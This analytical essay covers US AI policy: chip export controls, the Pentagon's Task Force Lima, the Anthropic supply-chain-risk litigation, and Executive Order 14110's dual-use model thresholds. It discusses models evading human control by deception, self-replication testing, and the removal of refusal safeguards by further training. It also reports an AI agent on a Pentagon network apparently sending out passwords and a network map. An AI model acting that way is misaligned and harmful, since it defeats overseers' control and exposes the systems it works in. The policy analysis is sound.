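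Kraus (2026) explains in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that Congress did include new limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chips, and authorized $150 million a year for two years to run the program. He considers the chip sales a notable exception to Washington's separation from Chinese technology.

### The rules in late 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could get around the controls by renting chips abroad. A data center in Malaysia with no Chinese owner could import Nvidia chips and let a firm in Beijing train models on them remotely. The Commerce Department closed much of this gap by issuing a rule that took effect on 19 November. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

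A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of roughly 760 H200s. These chips could repeat GPT-3's training in about twelve days if they ran at 40 percent of their top speed, which is typical for large training runs. Repeating GPT-4's training would take more than two years, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its compute. Small and medium projects can therefore continue, as long as the data center is not linked to others that push the total over the limit.

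The limit also applies to chips that are already installed. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data center needs a license before it starts providing this much compute to Chinese customers. Companies that already did so had 90 days to obtain one. The bureau reviews applications case by case, so it may still approve some large rentals. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

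The rule also requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight includes the United Arab Emirates as well. Washington made it easier for Chinese companies to buy the H200 at the start of 2026, then made it harder for them to rent the chip at the end of the year.

### Smuggling, DeepSeek and Chinese chips

Chips become harder to track once they leave the factory. CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little anyone knew about the scale of the smuggling. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department disclosed a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

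Some chips reached China through the factories that made them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had made parts for a Chinese design firm, and those parts ended up in processors sold by Huawei, which was under American sanctions. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required stricter checks on chip factories' customers, and the bureau tightened them again in November 2026.

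In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many people in Washington with a reasoning model nearly as good as the best American ones. Its engineers had trained the underlying model on 2,048 H800 chips. They calculated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could sell to China under the 2022 rule until the revision stopped it. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence about the mistake in the first thresholds than about the controls as a whole. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

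China's own production is growing despite the controls. Without EUV machines, its factories print fine patterns in several passes on older DUV machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. In June 2025, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By April 2026, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, expected China's several hundred DUV machines to be able to print millions of advanced chip dies within the year. A die is the piece of silicon inside a finished chip. Huawei's leading AI processor uses two dies and also needs fast memory, which a December 2024 rule restricts, so China can make fewer of these processors than the number of dies suggests.

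Chinese firms bought much of their equipment legally. They spent more than $38 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, according to California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China’s Chipmaking Industry*. The article describes an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the committee's report, found that countrywide controls had kept only the most advanced tools out of China. Restrictions on particular companies helped somewhat when officials applied them strictly, but other companies could buy on their behalf. The National Security Commission on AI had asked for controls on some DUV equipment in 2021, but the Dutch government did not begin to restrict the most advanced DUV equipment until 2023.

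Researchers at CSIS have argued on both sides of the wider dispute. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* says the controls "turbocharged" China's effort to replace American tools and cost American firms money they would have spent on research. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* replies that China had been trying to end this dependence long before the controls. Both claims can be true, because a government that already wants its own industry may spend more on it once foreign suppliers become unreliable. *Balancing the Ledger* judges that the controls had a significant effect on China's chip industry, mainly because without EUV machines it should be unable to make the two most advanced generations of chips.

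Much of the disagreement depends on how soon powerful AI will arrive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued after DeepSeek's release that controls could decide whether China matched the United States in 2026 or 2027, when he expected AI to surpass people at almost everything. If AI advances that quickly, delaying China by a few years matters a great deal, even if the controls give it a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. If such systems are twenty years away, the critics' concerns about lost revenue and new competitors matter more. The evidence so far suggests that the controls made compute scarcer and more expensive in China but did not stop Chinese companies from building strong models.

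### What became of talent policy

In February 2022 the House passed a bill that included chip funding and, much as the commissioners had recommended, exempted foreign scientists and engineers with American doctorates from the limits on green cards. The final CHIPS and Science Act kept the chip funding but dropped the exemption.

Biden did what he could without Congress. His officials had already added 22 fields to a program that lets foreign graduates in science and technology work in the country for up to three years, and had clarified how researchers could qualify for visas for people of extraordinary ability. In Executive Order 14110, he directed agencies to make it easier for AI experts to get visas. None of these measures increased the number of green cards.

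In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, for workers outside the country. A large AI company can pay that for a leading researcher, but a university or start-up often cannot. In May 2025 the State Department had promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", but in August Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

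The commissioners had also wanted to screen students and researchers with ties to foreign militaries, but as an exception. Their chapter on technology protection noted that 85 to 90 percent of Chinese students who earned doctorates in the United States stayed afterward. A policy that discouraged all of them would deprive the country of people who usually stay.

The 2022 chip rule also restricted China's access to talent. It required American citizens and permanent residents to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Some American engineers in China had to choose between their jobs and their legal status in the United States.

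The government's efforts to recruit technologists had uneven results. Congress founded neither the Digital Service Academy nor the National Reserve Digital Corps. Biden's agencies hired more than 200 AI specialists by the middle of 2024. The Trump administration closed 18F, a unit of government software engineers, in March 2025, and that December announced a "Tech Force" of about 1,000 technologists who would serve for two years. The Army also made four technology executives part-time officers in its reserve, which resembles the commission's proposed digital corps on a very small scale.

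Export controls can do little about researchers whom China trains itself. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston at the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time in the United States and left. Better immigration rules might have kept some of them.

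## Task Force Lima and the Pentagon's use of large language models

While the Commerce Department was limiting China's access to compute, the Pentagon had to decide how its own staff could use large language models. On 10 August 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to work on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or computer code. Craig Martell, who ran the CDAO, had told a conference that May that he was "scared to death" of how people might use ChatGPT, because it writes so fluently that readers believe it even when it is wrong.

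### The task force and its members

Hicks explained in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* (2023) that the department had to explore how the technology could help its missions and find ways to reduce the risks. She placed the task force in the CDAO's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate and told its members to work with the offices for policy, research, purchasing, intelligence and information systems. They had to speed up promising projects, connect people working separately on the same problems, and teach staff to use the tools responsibly.

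The members could recommend rules but not issue them. They passed their lessons to a working council on responsible AI, which could send larger questions through the CDAO's own council to a management group under Hicks.

Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo led the task force. He had 18 months and a core team of about 15, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. Nearly 500 other people in the department helped as a secondary duty. Lugo said some of them were only "watching from the bleachers", while others were asking to take part.

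### What the staff wanted to do with language models

Lugo's team began by asking staff across the department how they were using generative AI or wanted to use it, and collected ideas through an online portal. By November 2023 the team had about 180 proposed uses, and Lugo later told DefenseScoop it had nearly 230. In February 2024 he estimated that 60 percent of the uses were for a chatbot, according to Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024). The department has not published the list, so outsiders cannot check how he classified the uses.

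Hicks gave three examples of uses for language models: fixing software, assessing battle damage faster, and summarizing open and secret documents. Lugo described a tool that would answer employees' questions about personnel rules by searching the military's manuals. Some units had already built such tools into their daily work, although Hicks thought it too early to call most of them operational. She said that most commercial language models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles for AI.

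Lugo planned to focus on low-risk work. After the inventory, his team would join existing projects, learn how to test them, and use the lessons to recommend policy. The team also asked companies for help with the technical problems and received more than 120 replies.

### The interim rules

In the fall of 2023 the CDAO issued interim rules for staff on generative AI. The rules are not public, but a spokesperson described them for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance 'delves into the risks' of generative AI*. Offices could allow the tools but had to write down the risks of each use, justify the risks they accepted and plan how to reduce the others. In public chatbots, staff could enter only material that the department had cleared for public release, which excluded secret or sensitive information, including personal and health data. Staff remained responsible for any decision they made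 with a chatbot's help. The CDAO advised them to check the chatbot's answers and encouraged them to label documents written with it.

Each armed service could set stricter rules, and the Space Force temporarily stopped its members from using web-based tools such as ChatGPT because it was worried about data security. Lugo did not object, but he thought public chatbots were useful for first drafts of routine documents and for learning how the technology behaves.

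### Summarizing intelligence, from proposal to approval

Suppose an intelligence office receives 500 reports a day and wants a language model to summarize each one in a paragraph. In 2024, someone there could have submitted the idea on the task force's portal. The office would also have had to write the risk assessment that the interim rules required.

Next, somebody has to decide how accurate the summaries must be. The office might decide, for example, that no more than one summary in a hundred may contain a false statement. Lugo's team was developing "acceptability criteria" for this purpose, along with a scale for rating how mature a model is at a given task. He compared this to self-driving cars, which may be ready for some road conditions and not for others.

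Engineers then test the model. The US Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) called for tests in a controlled environment and warned that generative AI is non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs. One good summary therefore proves little. A model that makes a mistake in 3 percent of its summaries still has about a 5 percent chance of getting a hundred in a row right, because 0.97 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.05. With a 3 percent error rate, the office would send out 15 faulty summaries a day. To rule out an error rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, testers would have to check about 300 summaries without finding a mistake.

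The model also needs an authority to operate, which is a security official's permission to run software on a military network. The official may first grant temporary permission for testing. The process was designed for software that changes slowly, and by the time an official approves a model, its developer may have released a better one.

Analysts using the tool can catch an invented detail by checking the summary against the report. Omissions are harder to notice, because to find one they would have to read the full report, which the tool was meant to spare them. A summary may also need a higher classification than its sources. One report might mention a ship's fuel order and another its crew's canceled leave, and together they could reveal when the ship will sail. The Pentagon calls this problem classification by aggregation, and the task force wanted more research on it.

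Staff and contractors can also bypass the whole process. In October 2026 WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to an unclassified Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies used. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, the agent reportedly ran there for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit, but did not clarify whether it denied that the contractor had made the connection.

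### What the task force concluded

On 11 December 2024, Radha Plumb, Martell's successor, closed the task force after 16 months. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) reported "widespread opportunities" for generative AI in both military operations and office work. It gave no number of uses and no estimate of the time or money the early projects had saved, so it is better evidence of what was holding the projects back than of how useful they were.

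The members named several obstacles. Language models made false statements, could not explain their answers, had security weaknesses and were hard to test. The department had too few people who understood them, and even the most advanced projects were short of compute. Its procurement rules were suited to hardware, and its network approvals could not keep up with the technology.

They advised the department to rely on commercial models and do its own research only where those were not good enough for military work. They also wanted it to make sure it could license frontier models. They recommended that, in the meantime, it expand NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, chatbots that the Air Force and the Army ran on their own networks, so that employees would have less reason to paste government information into public chatbots.

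On the same day, the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a public guide to help offices follow the department's newer rules on generative AI. That July, Plumb had told Defense One (2024) that such limits would allow "responsible risk-taking".

### From experiments to contracts

Plumb replaced the task force with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the CDAO ran with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. The cell focused on 15 areas of use the task force had identified. Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell* reported that the CDAO had sorted them into warfighting, such as command and decision support, and management, such as finance, personnel and health records. Two areas from each group became pilot projects for frontier models, according to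 a department article on the website of the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing.

The cell began with about $100 million for fiscal 2024 and 2025. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CDAO Sunsets Task Force Lima, Launches AI RCC* reported how the department planned to spend it:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Generative AI from new and emerging companies | $40 million |
| Pilot projects with frontier models | $35 million |
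| Compute and a protected environment for development | $20 million |
| Rapid experiments with users | $5 million |

Seven months later the CDAO announced its agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, so together they could be worth eight times the cell's starting budget. Actual spending can be far lower. When the Pentagon first disclosed OpenAI's agreement, in June 2025, it had committed just under $2 million. The Pentagon wanted the four companies to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself instead of answering one question at a time.

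On 9 December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website where about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors could use commercial models for unclassified work. The first model available was Google's Gemini. By February 2026 the department reported about 1.1 million unique users, a number that includes anyone who had tried the site once. The department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok that summer.

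Some users found GenAI.mil much less capable than AI tools they could buy themselves. One unnamed official told DefenseScoop that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home, because GenAI.mil could not read the official's email or run agents (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This is one person's estimate, and access may have varied, since the department was training sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July. Another unnamed official in the same article required staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in.

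Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, in which he accepted "imperfect alignment" as the lesser risk, made speed the main goal. It set up seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil and a project to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth wanted the department to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He also gave officials 180 days to put the phrase "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

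### A new technology on the old agenda

On 30 May 2023, ten weeks before Hicks signed her memo, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies expected their models to lead to systems at least as capable as people. Yet neither Hicks's memo nor the task force's closing summary mentions AGI or loss of control. Hicks called the technology potentially "transformative", but asked how it could make the department more effective at its existing work.

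The commissioners had approached AI the same way in 2021, and three years later the task force's members listed much the same obstacles to adoption. Their worries about false answers and inadequate testing also follow the commission's chapter on when people can rely on an AI system. The main addition was compute, which they gave the same urgency as talent.

Treating language models as ordinary software was sensible for the models of 2023. Most of the proposed uses were chatbots, and a chatbot that answers questions about leave policy cannot do much damage by itself. The approach also let the department use its existing rules and offices. It suits agents less well, because an agent with access to a network can do harm before anyone reads its output. Congress responded to part of this problem in the defense act for 2026 by ordering a common framework for assessing the department's models, as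 the Congressional Research Service notes.

The old agenda also failed to prepare the department for its dependence on suppliers. The commissioners had not discussed what would happen if a supplier set conditions on how the military could use its product. When Google left Project Maven in 2018, other companies could provide image-recognition software, but very few companies make frontier models. One model can serve thousands of offices, so a single supplier's rules can affect all of them. The supplier can write limits into the contract or train the model to refuse certain requests, and later versions may behave differently.

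### The dispute with Anthropic

The military came to depend on Anthropic's Claude models before the two sides had agreed on such conditions. The department first used Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), while Anthropic dates the first use to March 2025. Claude ran on classified networks, including in the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, later said the Pentagon had been wrong to become "solely reliant on one model", regardless of any dispute with its maker.

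Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how to put Claude on GenAI.mil broke down in September 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it offered to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

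In February 2026, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's two exceptions would have restricted the military little. The department objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations its software could support. A commander cannot easily plan around a tool that may refuse an order, and voters cannot remove the head of a company as they can a president.

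Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he accepted the military's right to make operational decisions and wanted to exclude only two broad kinds of use. He thought frontier models were too unreliable to control weapons without people. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This is a good reason for Congress to change the law. It is less clear that a supplier should fill the gap through its contracts, although Congress had not acted and Anthropic was free not to sell.

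The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic was refusing. In November 2026 Michael told CNBC that the company's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", a much longer list than Anthropic's two exceptions. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduced his remarks. He may have meant Anthropic's general terms of service rather than the final offer Anthropic describes.

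On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which was then beginning, even after the talks had collapsed.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March and again, more fully, in August. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's actions, including a ban on defense contractors doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military", and calls the record supporting them "slim". Lin found that officials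 had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing the government, which violated the First Amendment. She also found that they had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a different view from the start, refusing in April to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war. The court heard arguments on 19 May and ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

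The law in that case concerns the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product the government buys. The majority read "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works, even with good intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work the military considered necessary.

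By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after installation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited cases in which Claude had supposedly refused government requests, although Anthropic had later fixed those cases.

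Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to a news report also carried by Formosa Deportiva as *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading has a practical advantage because the majority's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI, Google and xAI, since every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests and sends out updates. A defense secretary would still have to find that the risk was serious and that no milder measure would work, but the court accepted Hegseth's findings on both points with little resistance.

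Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. Its lawyers wrote that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

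For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar the rest of the government from buying it. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic has said the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business. The company still sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so the Pentagon has limited power over a company of this size.

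Michael said on 10 September that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models and would finish by the end of the month. He claimed that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, though he had an obvious interest in calling the change a success. Using several suppliers makes the department less vulnerable to any one of them, but it still depends on a handful of companies. It also remains interested in Anthropic's technology. In May, Michael had described the company's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and repairing security flaws in software, as "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

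## Executive Order 14110 and the category of dual-use foundation models

While Task Force Lima was asking Pentagon staff how they wanted to use language models, White House officials were considering what harm the most powerful ones might do. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, most of them on subjects other than national security, such as discrimination, workers, privacy and visas. In the short part that changed national security policy, Biden gave a kind of commercial product a legal name, "dual-use foundation model", and told the Commerce Department to collect reports from the companies that make it. Until then, a company could train a model of any size without telling the government.

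### The definition, clause by clause

"Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. The rest of the definition, in section 3(k), starts from the Stanford researchers' idea of a foundation model, which developers train on broad data, generally by self-supervision, and people can use in many contexts. In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the training data itself, as when a model predicts the next word of an existing sentence. These clauses exclude single-purpose software, including the image-recognition programs the commissioners mostly had in mind.

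The model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights. GPT-3, with 175 billion, easily meets this requirement. Google's Gemma-7B, with roughly seven billion, does not, regardless of its capabilities. This is probably the weakest clause, because developers keep making small models more capable.

The model must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The second possibility matters because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and other people can often undo this with a little more training. For the same reason, a model counts even if its developer sells it with safeguards, such as a chatbot's refusal to discuss nerve gas.

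Executive Order 14110 gave three examples of dangerous models. One could make it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in software. The third could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

This last example appears to be the first time a federal policy text treated evasion of human control as a danger of AI models. The commissioners had called for alignment research in 2021, but only as advice. The order's drafters did not specify who does the evading, however, so the clause could also cover a person who uses a model to deceive inspectors. The clause also addresses whether a model is able to help evade control, but not whether it tends to do so.

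### Where the three dangers came from

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had already agreed to test for similar dangers in voluntary commitments they made to the White House on 21 July 2023. The commitments covered future models more powerful than any then available. The companies promised to test whether a model could make weapons easier to build, help people find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself, and to protect unreleased weights. The first two tests closely match the first two examples in the order's definition. Self-replication is missing from the definition but appears in the order's list of test results to report.

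Senators had heard the same concerns that year. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and cited self-replication as an ability to test for. In July, Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps for a large biological attack. Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio testified beside him and warned about losing control of systems more capable than people. The hearings made these dangers familiar in Washington, but they are poor evidence of who wrote the definition.

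The order's example about human control most closely matches a passage in the research paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which listed four abilities that might make a model dangerous enough to regulate. One was "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", almost exactly the order's phrase. Two others were weapons and cyberattacks. The order's drafters left out the fourth, personalized disinformation, and added radiological and nuclear weapons.

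The paper lists 24 contributors, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the commissioner who had long studied the risk of losing control of AI. A note says they did not all endorse every claim. The paper first appeared in July 2023 and was later revised, so the shared wording is better evidence of a common source than of who wrote the phrase first. The phrase may also have reached the order through RAND, whose staff reportedly supplied drafts of the reporting rules.

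Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards, reports to the government, and some way to make companies comply, possibly licenses. Biden ordered work on the standards and reports. A general licensing system would have needed a new law, and Congress had not passed one.

### What companies had to report

Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies that were developing dual-use models or showed that they intended to. Each company had to describe its training plans and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers, and disclose who owned and held the model's weights and how it guarded them.

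The company also had to hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which people act as attackers to find out what they can make a model do. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler wrote that the requirement put pressure on companies to test. The order gave officials no power to delay a release, even if the results alarmed them.

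Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Under a different law, which covers economic emergencies, Biden told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who used their computers to train large models. This was an early attempt to address chip rental, an issue the department returned to in November 2026.

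### The Defense Production Act

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require the reports from developers. Congress passed the act in 1950, early in the Korean War, and it is best known for letting presidents put military orders ahead of private ones. It also lets the government demand information from companies to assess industries that matter to defense, a power the Commerce Department had used for decades to survey manufacturers. At the end of January 2024, the White House announced that the department had used the act to compel reports from leading AI developers. The act generally keeps such information confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the reports were.

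That September the department proposed making the reports permanent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes the reporting as mandatory for the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, then answered the bureau's follow-up questions. By then lawyers treated the order's category and the industry's term as nearly the same. Paul Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* notes that people often call dual-use models "frontier AI".

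Critics argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, which Congress had written to mobilize factories, not to supervise a new technology that companies mostly sold to civilians. In March 2024 a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". Defenders replied that Biden had used only the act's power to collect information from companies, which is much milder than taking over production. That argument is strong for reports on computing clusters and the security of model weights, since the military may need the clusters and foreign spies may want the weights. It is weaker for reports on safety tests of consumer products. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

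### The thresholds in numbers

A company cannot always know in advance whether its model will be dangerous. Biden therefore told the commerce secretary to set technical conditions for reporting. Until those were set, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The usual estimate of a model's training compute is six times its parameters times the tokens (text fragments) in its training data. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. No developer has published both numbers for a model above the threshold, so the last row of this table describes a hypothetical one.

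| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion used per token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| Invented example | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 120% |

The drafters set the general threshold above every model then known. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists an estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, less than a quarter of the threshold. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above it. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had passed it, but xAI released that model in February 2025, a month after the order ended. The threshold still had some effect while the order was in force, because companies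 preparing larger models had to report their plans.

The biological threshold of 10²³ operations was much easier to reach. Training GPT-3 took about three times that much compute. In June 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. Such a model does not fit neatly within the order's definition, which refers to broad data, because protein data are not broad. The drafters seem to have wanted reports on biological models whether or not they were general.

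A computing cluster had to be reported if it was in one data center, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. One Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to reach that limit, or half as many using their faster 8-bit operations. Running at 40 percent of its top speed, such a cluster would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to train a model at the general threshold. Officials could therefore use the cluster reports to see who was able to train a reportable model within about a month. The bureau's proposed permanent rule raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second.

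### Compute as a measure of danger

*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the 10²⁶ figure arbitrary and argues that counting operations may not show which models are risky. Anderljung and colleagues had offered the figure as an example of one option, without recommending it or claiming that danger starts there. They noted some practical advantages: a developer can calculate compute before training begins, and anyone able to spend about $100 million on a training run can probably also afford to comply.

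The same paper describes two ways the threshold could fail. Developers learn to get more from each operation, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. If the compute needed for an ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for language models, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take an eighth as many two years later. A developer could also publish a model just under the threshold, and someone else could train it further until it exceeded the threshold.

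DeepSeek provides the clearest example of the first problem. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, the company released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled the best American ones. It had built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, whose training used about 3 percent of the compute set as the order's reporting threshold. The order could not have bound a company in China, but an American developer could have used similar methods without having to report to the government.

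Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for finding models that need a closer look. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts this use but notes that better data and designs can improve a model without more compute. Biden's order fits the defense fairly well, since crossing the threshold only triggered a reporting requirement, and the commerce secretary could change the threshold. But a filter is useful only if it rarely misses a dangerous model, and R1 suggests that the order would soon have needed a lower threshold or a test of what models can do.

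Another objection concerns security more than measurement. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that if a government collects reports on every leading model and cluster, those reports could become a prime target for espionage.

### Models with open weights

Some developers, including Meta, publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, study and change them. This helps researchers and small companies, but the developer cannot take the weights back, and users can remove the safeguards. The order's reporting rules fit such models badly because they require companies to describe how they protect their weights, which makes little sense when the weights are public. Biden did not restrict publication, but gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy.

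The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published its report on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model in the table above. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time. It considered marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risk grew.

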